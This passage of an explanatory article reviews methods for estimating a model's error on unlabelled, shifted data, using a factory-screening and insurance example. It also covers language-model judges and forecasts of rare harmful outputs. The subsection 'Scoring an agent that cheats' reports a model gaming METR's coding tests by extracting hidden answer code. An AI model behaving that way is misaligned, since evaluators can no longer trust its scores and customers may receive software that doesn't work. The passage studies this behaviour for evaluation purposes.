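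### Training models to find the mistakes

Chen, Liu and colleagues take a more active approach. Instead of hoping that ordinary models will disagree where the tested model is wrong, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train an ensemble to do so:

1. Train several networks on the old labelled data.
2. Mark a deployment case as a probable mistake if their majority answer differs from the tested model's answer.
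3. Give each marked case the majority answer as a provisional label, and train the networks further on the old data and the marked cases, with less weight on the marked ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The final share of marked cases is the estimated error.

Unlike an agreement line, this also identifies particular cases for an inspector to check. The researchers tested two kinds of ensemble on 59 pairs of old and new data sets. One used networks with different random starting weights. The other used networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike in their internal features. The average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

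| Data | Average confidence | Random starts | Matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from different sources | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted photographs | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews | 29.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Matching features worked better everywhere except on the wildlife cameras, where the mix of animals had changed, so an operator needs some idea of how the data has shifted before choosing an ensemble.

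The paper proves that the estimate will be accurate under three conditions. The ensemble must rarely err where the tested model is right, and it must mostly disagree with the tested model on the cases already flagged. On the tested model's remaining mistakes, the ensemble must either be right or give varied answers. The theorem makes no explicit assumption about the new data, but these conditions concern correct answers, so confirming them requires labels. The marked parts would violate the third condition if every model in the ensemble classified the marks as cracks. Step 2 would then never flag those parts, however many times it was repeated.

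### An upper limit from a hostile critic

Rosenfeld and Garg derive an upper limit on the error, instead of an estimate, by training a second classifier, called a critic, to disagree with the tested model as much as possible on deployment inputs while agreeing with it on source inputs. They define the *disagreement discrepancy* between classifiers *f* and *h* as their disagreement rate in deployment minus their disagreement rate on the source:

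$$\Delta(f,h)=\Pr_{P_D}\big[f(X)\neq h(X)\big]-\Pr_{P_S}\big[f(X)\neq h(X)\big]$$

Suppose *h* were the true labelling, *y\**. Disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong, so the deployment error of *f* is exactly its source error plus Δ(*f*, *y\**). Nobody knows *y\** in deployment, but if the trained critic *h′* has at least as large a discrepancy, then, leaving out an allowance for sampling noise,

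$$R_{P_D}(f)\le R_{P_S}(f)+\Delta(f,h')$$

The inequality assumes that moving from familiar to unfamiliar data raises the critic's disagreement with the model at least as much as it raises the model's true error. This assumption replaces the λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which required deployment labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it on the grounds that the critic, unlike the true labels, is chosen to make a particular model fail. They also cite evidence that their family of critics may contain rules very close to the true labelling. But training only approximates the critic with the largest rise in disagreement, so the assumption must hold for the critic that training actually finds.

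In the screening example, if the critic's only input is the flag, the worst-case critic labels every part sound. The discrepancy is then the 21-point rise in the flag rate, and the limit is 39%, the same as the measurable part of Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This limit is too low, because the marked parts cause an error of 44.1%. A critic given the whole photograph could learn to disagree with the model only on the marked parts, which would raise the limit to 49.8% and make it valid again.

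More flexible critics are therefore safer, up to a point. A critic flexible enough to contradict the model on every deployment photograph and agree with it on every old one would give a limit of 118%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. An insurer has to judge how complicated the true labelling might be, because it can't work that out from the unlabelled data.

### A foundation model as the second opinion

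The screening model and its twins learned from the same labelled parts, so unsurprisingly they share mistakes. An outside model might not share them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP or SigLIP in a method called FRAP. Both are foundation models trained on large collections of images and text.

1. Ask both the tested model and the foundation model for class probabilities on each deployment image.
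2. Rescale the foundation model's probabilities with a single temperature, chosen to bring them as close as possible to the tested model's.
3. Average the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image.
4. Score each image by multiplying the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged one and adding up the results.
5. Count low scores as mistakes, using a threshold set on validation data as in ATC.

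Suppose the screening model is 97% confident that a marked part is faulty, and the foundation model, after rescaling, is 80% confident that it is sound. The score is 0.61. It would be 0.87 if the foundation model were instead 80% confident that the part is faulty. When the foundation model is right, its disagreement can therefore reveal a confident mistake by the screening model, depending on where the threshold is set.

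Over 18 groups of image tests, FRAP with CLIP was off by 6.53 percentage points on average. The next best method, a version of confidence optimal transport with a threshold, was off by 6.72. FRAP was the most accurate method in only six of the groups. It was off by 2.1 points on new versions of a standard set of small photographs, where the best earlier method was off by 7.0, but by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where DoC was off by 2.0.

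The researchers also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, which contain no information about the images. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's 8.45. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that much of FRAP's accuracy comes from the tested model's own confidence and the threshold, and only a modest part from the foundation model.

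The paper describes the foundation model as independent of the tested one, but its main experiments don't measure how often both are wrong about the same image. FRAP also reduces any independence between them, because it adjusts the foundation model's confidence to match the tested model's and then mixes in the tested model's answers. Even models trained separately can make the same mistakes. For example, a harmless scratch that looks like a crack may fool any model that has learned what cracks look like. Shared mistakes are also a concern when one language model grades another.

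The estimate depends heavily on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. Suppose the factory knew that the foundation model errs on 10% of deployment parts and that the two models disagree on 30%. The screening model's error would be 20% if they shared no mistakes, 25% if their mistakes were independent, and 40% if the screening model made every mistake the foundation model makes. Inspectors could estimate the overlap by checking some of the deployment parts, but they would have to include parts on which the models agree, because any shared mistakes would be among those.

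## How accurate the estimators are on new kinds of shift

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on data sets they chose. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran ten label-free estimators on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets. Some of the data sets contain artificial corruptions such as blur, and the others contain natural shifts such as new camera positions, drawing styles or hospitals.

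### What ODP-Bench found

For each data set, every method scored dozens of models without seeing the labels. The researchers then compared the order of the scores with the order of the models' true accuracies, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers called a method effective on a data set if ρ exceeded 0.7.

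Seven of the methods appeared in the last two sections. The other three are neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly; the dispersion score, which measures how far apart a model's features for different predicted classes lie; and meta-distribution energy, a score based on the model's raw outputs. Averaging each method's results over the data sets gives:

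| Method | Average ρ | Data sets with ρ above 0.7 | Lowest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.68 | 19 | −0.10 |
| Agreement lines | 0.67 | 20 | −0.64 |
| COT with a threshold | 0.59 | 18 | −0.88 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.51 | 15 (of 27) | −0.79 |
| Dispersion score | 0.47 | 7 | −0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 7 | −0.78 |
| COT | 0.36 | 7 | −0.96 |
| MaNo | 0.34 | 4 | −0.47 |
| DoC | 0.26 | 5 | −0.75 |
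| Meta-distribution energy | −0.34 | 0 | −0.89 |

Meta-distribution energy mostly correlated negatively with accuracy, but on chest X-rays the correlation was +0.54, so an operator who reversed the score would favour the worse models there. DoC's average may be low partly because the benchmark describes it as the change in confidence alone, without the source error that Guillory and colleagues add.

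The researchers conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. Averaged over all ten methods, ρ was 0.63 on the four corrupted data sets and 0.36 on the other 25. The results for individual data sets are less tidy:

| Shift | ATC | Agreement lines | COT with a threshold | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
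| Corrupted photographs (TinyImageNet-C) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 2 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| New ImageNet photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Cell microscopy (RxRx1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Nine methods were effective on the natural shift in NICO++, but only two were effective on TinyImageNet-C, which the researchers tested at its most severe level of corruption. They suggest that NICO++ is closer to pure covariate shift because its new backgrounds change the inputs without much changing how labels relate to them. "Generally fail" is also less true of the best methods than of the typical one, since ATC and agreement lines were each effective on 16 of the 25 natural shifts.

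The worst results came from subpopulation shifts, where the test data contain only a group that the models handle badly. In one, models had to recognise blond hair in photographs of men. They had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they gave wrong answers with high confidence. COT and its thresholded version did especially badly on these data sets, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.96, so an operator who used them to choose a model would have tended to choose one of the worst. Both methods assume that the mix of labels stays about the same, which is false when the test data contain a single group.

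Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but some compared only models with the same architecture. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is a harder test and closer to the choice an operator faces.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation of why disagreement between models can estimate their error requires the ensemble to be calibrated. Yu and colleagues found that calibration was much worse on cell microscopy images than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, yet agreement ranked the models better on the microscopy images, with a ρ of 0.98 compared with 0.93. Agreement can therefore rank models well even when calibration is poor. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a correct ranking doesn't require disagreement to equal the error.

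### Ranking and level

An estimator can rank deployments perfectly and still be badly wrong about each one. Suppose that five factories use the screening model, and an estimator gives these figures:

| Factory | True error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 4% |
| B | 18% | 8% |
| C | 23% | 13% |
| D | 29% | 19% |
| E | 36% | 26% |

The estimates rank the factories correctly, so ρ is 1, but every estimate is ten percentage points too optimistic. If each factory screens 1,000 parts, an insurer who trusted the estimates would expect 700 mistakes and have to pay for 1,200. The shortfall is proportionally largest where the model is most accurate. At factory A, the model makes three and a half times as many mistakes as expected.

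Estimates can also be close to the true errors but rank them badly. If the true errors were 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%, and the estimates were the same numbers in reverse order, ρ would be −1. But no estimate would be off by more than four percentage points, and the insurer would predict the total number of mistakes exactly.

A constant bias of ten points would be easy to correct after inspectors had checked enough parts at one factory. Finding out whether the bias is constant would take labels from several factories.

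ODP-Bench reports rankings because many of its methods don't estimate an error rate, and a ranking is enough for choosing a model. It also ranks different models on the same data, whereas an insurer typically needs to know one model's error on one customer's data. A high score in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an insurer can base a premium on a method's estimates. For example, ATC ranked models almost perfectly on the cell microscopy images in ODP-Bench, but in Roschewitz and Glocker's microscopy test, which used different models, its estimates were off by an average of six percentage points.

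The tests of MOVAL by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues do measure levels, and they separate artificial from real changes. In three medical tasks, a network had to outline structures in scans. The researchers altered scans from the original source to create artificial shifts, and collected scans from other machines or institutions for the real ones. The average errors in MOVAL's estimates of the F1 score, in percentage points, were:

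| Task | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions | 2.1 | 25.5 |

Artificial changes were a fair guide to real ones for the heart and prostate, but they were off by a factor of twelve for brain lesions. On brain lesion scans from the other machines, no method in the comparison had an average error below 16.8 points. The paper's overall figure for three-dimensional scans, 7.7 points, is the average of three errors of about 2 and one of 25.5, so it is not close to any of the four.

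### Estimators that learn from past shifts

Another approach is to collect many shifted data sets with known accuracies and train a second model to predict accuracy from a description of the shift. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, did this with artificial shifts:

1. Take labelled images from the source distribution.
2. Give them new backgrounds, and apply three of six changes, such as rotation or brightness. The labels stay the same.
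3. Run the classifier on the altered set and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat this to make 1,000 or more sets, and fit a regression that predicts the accuracy of each.
5. Apply the regression to the unlabelled deployment data.

The simpler version describes a data set by one number, the Fréchet distance between the classifier's internal features on the training data and on the new data:

$$\text{FD}=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_D\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_D-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_D)^{1/2}\big)$$

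Here μ is the average of the features and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. The fuller version is a small neural network that receives this distance along with summaries of the new data's average and covariance. Deng and Zheng tested both on five real data sets:

| Data set | True accuracy (%) | Distance only | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
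| Scanned digits (USPS) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| PASCAL photographs | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech photographs | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The Caltech photographs show why distance alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. Their plain backgrounds make them look very unlike the training images, but also make the objects easier to recognise. The regression on distance predicts lower accuracy for images that differ more from the training set, so it underestimates accuracy on these photographs by almost 14 points.

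The neural network was never off by more than about four points, even on house numbers, where the classifier was wrong three times in four. But it was tested on only five data sets. On the three sets of photographs, counting the answers with more than 70% confidence worked even better. That rule failed badly on the digits, and an operator without labels couldn't have known which method to trust.

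Deng and Zheng state that their method assumes the image transformations approximate real-world changes. If the new images contained entirely different classes, the regression would still return an incorrect accuracy estimate.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, extend the idea to models that the evaluator has never seen. Their method, MetaEvaluator, learns from a pool of reference models:

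1. Generate a large labelled collection of shifted data, and draw 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples from it.
2. For each reference model and subset, record the true accuracy and three measures of how far the model's features have moved from those on its training data.
3. Train a small network to predict accuracy from these measures and a *context vector*, a list of numbers that represents the particular model. Training alternates between adjusting the vectors and adjusting the network that all the models share.
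4. For a new model, run it on some of the labelled subsets and adjust only its context vector.
5. Measure the shift in the unlabelled deployment data and predict the accuracy.

Step 4 needs labelled data from the collection, not from the deployment. Setting up the system took about three hours, and evaluating each new model took a minute or two.

The estimates were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for models that turn questions into database queries, compared with 9.6 for the next best method. For image classifiers, the average was 3.8, compared with 9.7. For five language models that the evaluator could observe only through their text output, it was 4.7, compared with 10.9.

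These results depend on how well the reference pool covers the new case. The average error was 3.1 points when at least three-quarters of the test architectures also appeared in the pool, and 7.5 when fewer than a quarter did. Reducing coverage of the shifted data to a quarter or less raised the error from 3.1 to 6.8. Accuracy fell gradually, but these tests used shifts that the researchers had thought to create or collect.

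A learned evaluator also has the identifiability problem. The description of the shift computed from the new supplier's marked parts is the same whether the marks are harmless (44.1% error) or real cracks (12.3%). An evaluator trained to minimise squared error on both cases equally often would estimate 28.2%, which is about 16 points off in either case. If its training collection contained only real cracks, it would estimate 12.3%, with no indication that the error could be different.

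### The estimator's own error

Researchers can measure an estimator's error only on shifts for which they have labels. Write $\hat R(D)$ for the estimated error on a deployment distribution *D*, and

$$e(D)=R_D(f)-\hat R(D)$$

for the amount by which it is too optimistic. A benchmark gives the typical size of *e(D)* over the shifts it contains. An insurer needs to know *e(D)* for the next customer, whose shift may be of a different kind. The estimator's error on a new kind of shift is thus itself an out-of-distribution quantity, and a benchmark is a test set whose cases are shifts instead of photographs.

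Choosing an estimator by its results on one kind of shift can be misleading. COT's correlation was 0.98 on corrupted small photographs but −0.96 on photographs of birds against unusual backgrounds. MOVAL's error was 2.1 points on altered brain scans and 25.5 points in another test.

Some of these failures come with warning signs. In the radar study, Zang and colleagues found that changes in the mix of predicted labels, which an operator can monitor, affected the error of average confidence more than that of optimal transport. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend manual review or more labels if different measures of confidence give conflicting estimates, or if the estimated mix of labels is far from that of the validation data. These checks are worth making, but they can't detect a shift like the marked parts if it makes every measure of confidence equally wrong.

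### What an empirical margin would require

Arguably, insurers don't need to understand every shift. If they know an estimator's errors on a broad collection of past deployments, they can add a margin based on the size of those errors.

The statistics behind this are simple. Suppose that an insurer has the values of *e* for *n* past deployments, and that the next deployment is *exchangeable* with them, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely. The next value then has at most a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones:

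$$\Pr\big[e_{n+1}\le\max(e_1,\dots,e_n)\big]\ge\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 19 past deployments, the largest past shortfall serves as a 95% margin. A 99% margin requires 99 deployments. The calculation is attractive mainly because it needs no assumption about covariate shift, label shift or calibration.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) develops intervals of this kind for a model's error in a new domain. The researchers tested models that predict the sure sum of money that people value as much as a given gamble. Flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed economic theories for most groups of people when the models were trained and tested on the same group. The researchers then trained the models on some groups, tested them on others, and compared each error with the best achievable on the new group. The 81% interval ran from 1.02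 to 2.62 times the best achievable error for one economic theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest. The same approach would work for the errors of a label-free estimator if someone had collected them.

Each deployment provides at most one independent piece of evidence. A million inspected parts from one factory give one very precise measurement of *e*. Deng and Zheng made thousands of training sets, but those within each task came from the same source images and the same few transformations, so they represent far fewer independent shifts. Twenty factories that use the same camera and supplier wouldn't be twenty independent cases either.

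The collection also has to include deployments that went badly. If operators label their data only when a deployment seems to be going well, the margin will be too small. It will also be too small if the insurer tries ten estimators on the collection, keeps the one with the smallest errors, and calculates the margin from those same errors. The insurer can avoid this by choosing the estimator on one set of deployments and calculating the margin on another.

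The next customer must resemble the past ones, which is the original assumption applied to customers instead of data points. A customer who seeks insurance because its suppliers have just changed isn't a random draw from past deployments. Andrews and colleagues derive a modified procedure for a new domain that comes from a different population, but exchangeability alone no longer justifies the margin. Once the customer has a few labels, the insurer must also decide how much weight to give them relative to other customers' records, which actuaries call credibility weighting.

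A margin also doesn't limit how large the errors outside it can be. Suppose an insurer had seen five of the six MOVAL results for medical scans, all except the one for real brain lesions. The largest error among those five was 4.3 points, while the error for the brain lesions was 25.5 points. Even if the six cases had been exchangeable, the unseen one would have had a 1 in 6 chance of being the largest.

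Finally, the 95% is an average over all deployments, so the margin can still fail every time on one kind of shift. Suppose 96% of deployments involve new lighting, 4% involve a new supplier's marked parts, and a margin of 12 points covers every lighting change. For the marked parts, the error estimated from average confidence is 13.2%, so the insurer would allow for 25.2%, but the true error is 44.1%. The margin would hold in 96% of deployments but in none with marked parts. An insurer could calculate a separate margin for customers with new suppliers, but that would take at least 19 labelled deployments of that kind.

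## Language models and agents, whose errors are harder to define

An inspector can look at a part and tell whether the screening model was right about it. Suppose the factory also uses a language model to write a note to the supplier about each faulty part, and an *agent*, a language model that acts through other software, to return the parts and claim refunds. Many different notes would be acceptable, and the agent can go wrong at any point in a long series of actions. To estimate an error rate for either system, someone must first decide what counts as an error and what counts as a case.

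### Choosing what to count

The loss ℓ(f(X), Y) compares an answer with a label. The notes have no single correct Y, so a grader has to decide whether each one is acceptable. A grader who looks only for false statements might reject 6% of the notes, while one who also rejects notes that leave out the batch number might reject 15%. Both graders are right, because they are measuring different losses. An insurer would want the loss closer to what the policy pays for.

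This also weakens some of the label-free estimators. Two models will almost never write the same note word for word, so their raw disagreement rate is close to 100% however good they are. A model's probabilities for its next words partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase a sentence, so low confidence in the wording needn't mean the content is wrong.

An agent's error rate also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose each return takes 20 actions and 1% of actions are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the share of returns with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If the factory counts a delivery of five returns as one task, the same agent's error rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%.

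Mistakes may not be independent, however. If 200 wrong actions in 1,000 returns come in runs of five, each run caused by one misread order number, only 40 returns (4%) are affected. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it before it costs anything. The error rate per action therefore doesn't determine the number of losses.

An agent's earlier actions also change what it sees later. An agent that files a claim under the wrong order number must then handle a reply from the supplier that a more careful agent would never have received. The deployment distribution therefore depends partly on the agent, so records from an older agent may not represent the inputs of a newer one.

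### Scoring an agent that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, encountered the scoring problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

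METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
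|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why that interval is wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The interval for the standard rule excludes the estimates from the other two rules because it accounts only for sampling error under that rule, not for uncertainty about which rule to use.

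Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible of the three for an insurer, because a customer whose coding agent passes the tests by looking up the answers may receive software that doesn't work. But any cheating METR missed still counts as success under this rule. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating in a customer's business could be quite different.

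### Two tests of label-free signals

Language models can also do ordinary classification, where the correct answers are clear. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unlabelled data can show how well a model will do on such a task zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples of the task. The researchers converted up to 1,000 rows from each of 31 data tables, in fields such as medicine, finance and transport, into text. They asked four models to predict the table's usual label from the rest of the row. Predicting other columns in the same way brought the total to 316 tasks.

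AUCs were above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. The table a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC. A good result on one column was therefore weak evidence about other columns, even those describing the same people or objects.

The best label-free signal was the standard deviation of the model's predicted probabilities. A model that gives nearly every row the same probability can't be separating the cases well. Across the 31 original tasks, this signal explained 60.5% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o, but only 27.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Asking a model to rate its own ability from a description of the task worked somewhat for GPT-4o and hardly at all for the smaller models.

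The signal is useful for screening out unpromising tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks whose predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. The largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, so most predictions on these tasks were close to 0 or 1. But there were large exceptions, and the predicted probabilities were often consistently too high or too low, even when they ranked the cases well. The tables were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

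Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, studied a classifier that moves between kinds of text. One dataset had tweets from 15 American cities, labelled as offensive or not. The other had Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, labelled as positive, neutral or negative. For each city or category in turn:

1. Train a classifier on it, or prompt a language model with examples from it.
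2. Give a second model examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers, and have it predict which answers will be wrong elsewhere.
3. Estimate accuracy in each of the other domains as the share of answers that the second model expects to be right.
4. Compare the order of these estimates with the order of the true accuracies, using Spearman's ρ.

The average correlations for some of the second models were:

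| Error predictor | Cities | Amazon categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| Linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |

The predictor that worked best for the cities was useless for the Amazon categories. Even 0.635 is below 0.7, the threshold ODP-Bench used to count a method as effective.

The rankings were better where the true accuracies were further apart. Their standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points across the cities but only 1.5 across the Amazon categories, so small errors in the estimates could easily reorder the categories. When the researchers widened the gaps artificially, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The rankings were also better when the second model's predictions matched the classifier's mistakes, but checking this requires labels. Failing to rank categories with such similar accuracies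 wouldn't matter much to an insurer, who needs the error rate rather than the ranking.

### A language model as judge

Grading open-ended outputs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge misses some errors and flags some good outputs as wrong, so the share of outputs it flags is not the error rate.

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Write *e* for the true error rate, *s* for the share of errors that the judge catches, and *u* for the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The flag rate *q* then satisfies

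$$q=s\,e+u\,(1-e),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{q-u}{s-u}$$

If the judge flags 12% of the factory's notes, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good notes, the error rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. Of every 1,000 notes, about 93 are wrong. The judge flags 75 of those and 45 of the 907 good ones, so more than a third of its flags are mistaken.

This is the same equation that gave the share of faulty parts under label shift, with the judge in place of the screening model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction stays valid when the error rate changes, as long as *s* and *u* stay the same. They estimate *s* and *u* from outputs that people have also graded, and their confidence interval allows for sampling error both in those outputs and in the ones graded only by the judge.

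The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. It removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. They had also split the same data at random into one part for measuring the judge and another for testing, so the judge's rates were the same in both by design.

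The human grades can also be used directly, without the judge. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen notes. Using those grades to estimate the judge's rates, and then running the judge on an unlimited number of other notes, gives the 9.3% figure a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Simply counting the errors among the 200 notes gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for their method to beat human grades alone, though a judge on an easier benchmark was. The correction is more attractive if human grades already exist from an earlier model or customer, but then the judge's rates may have changed. Prediction-powered inference, covered in the next section, combines the human grades with the judge's.

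### When the judge's rates change

In each row below, the judge flags 12% of notes:

| Errors caught | Good notes wrongly flagged | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 2% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 15.6% |

An insurer who kept using the old rates would estimate 9.3% every time. If a new version of the model wrote more fluently and its mistakes became harder to spot, the judge might catch only half of them, and the true error rate would then be two-thirds higher than the estimate. Running the judge on more notes wouldn't reveal the difference.

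Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences between two models answering the same biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as judge, the gap between *s* and *u* was 38 points for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 9 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was in fact the more accurate model by 4.8 points. The estimates of its lead, in percentage points, were:

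| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same judge rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate judge rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Correcting the comparison with shared rates made it much worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the resulting 95% intervals excluded the true value. Using separate rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. As in the label-shift correction, a small gap magnifies any mistake in the rates.

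Checking whether the judge's rates differ between models helps but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in the gap. The two models were almost equally accurate. Yet with Mistral Large as judge, the correction with shared rates estimated Gemma's accuracy to be 8.9 points lower than the other model's, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

### From small tests to rare failures

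If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests will probably miss it, but a service that handles a million should expect about ten cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such rare failures from the near misses in a small test.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. The *elicitation probability p* of a request is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Most requests have a tiny *p*, and the forecast concerns how large the highest values become as the number of requests grows:

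1. Measure *p* for each test request, by sampling many answers or by reading the model's probability for a particular answer.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each one:

$$\log\Pr(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. This gives the score that about one request in *n* exceeds, $\psi_n=-(\log n+b)/a$, which converts back into a probability.

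The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The upper tail of many distributions approaches a standard shape, the Gumbel distribution, for which this relationship is linear.

Suppose that one test request in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1%. The logarithm of *p* in base 10 has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of three-quarters, and the line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase:

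| Number of requests | Highest *p* to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The last three rows are extrapolations. Failures can also add up even when no single request is especially risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a *p* of 0.001%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72%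 of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

A developer could use forecasts this rough to decide which behaviours to investigate before release. But if an insurer's estimate of the probability of a loss could be ten times too high or too low, the premium based on it could be too.

For most of the forecasts, the largest test deployments were less than a thousand times the size of the test sets, and for some of the others they were at most a few thousand times the size. A popular service may handle billions of requests. More importantly, the method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and the researchers didn't test it on cases where they don't. If 1% of a million real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and each has a 1% chance of causing a failure, they add about 100 failures that the ten highest test scores wouldn't indicate. People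 who try to misuse a model make this problem worse, because they change their requests when the old ones stop working.

### Forecasts checked against later use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) compared simulated error rates with the rates observed after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then judged the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the same judge examined the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

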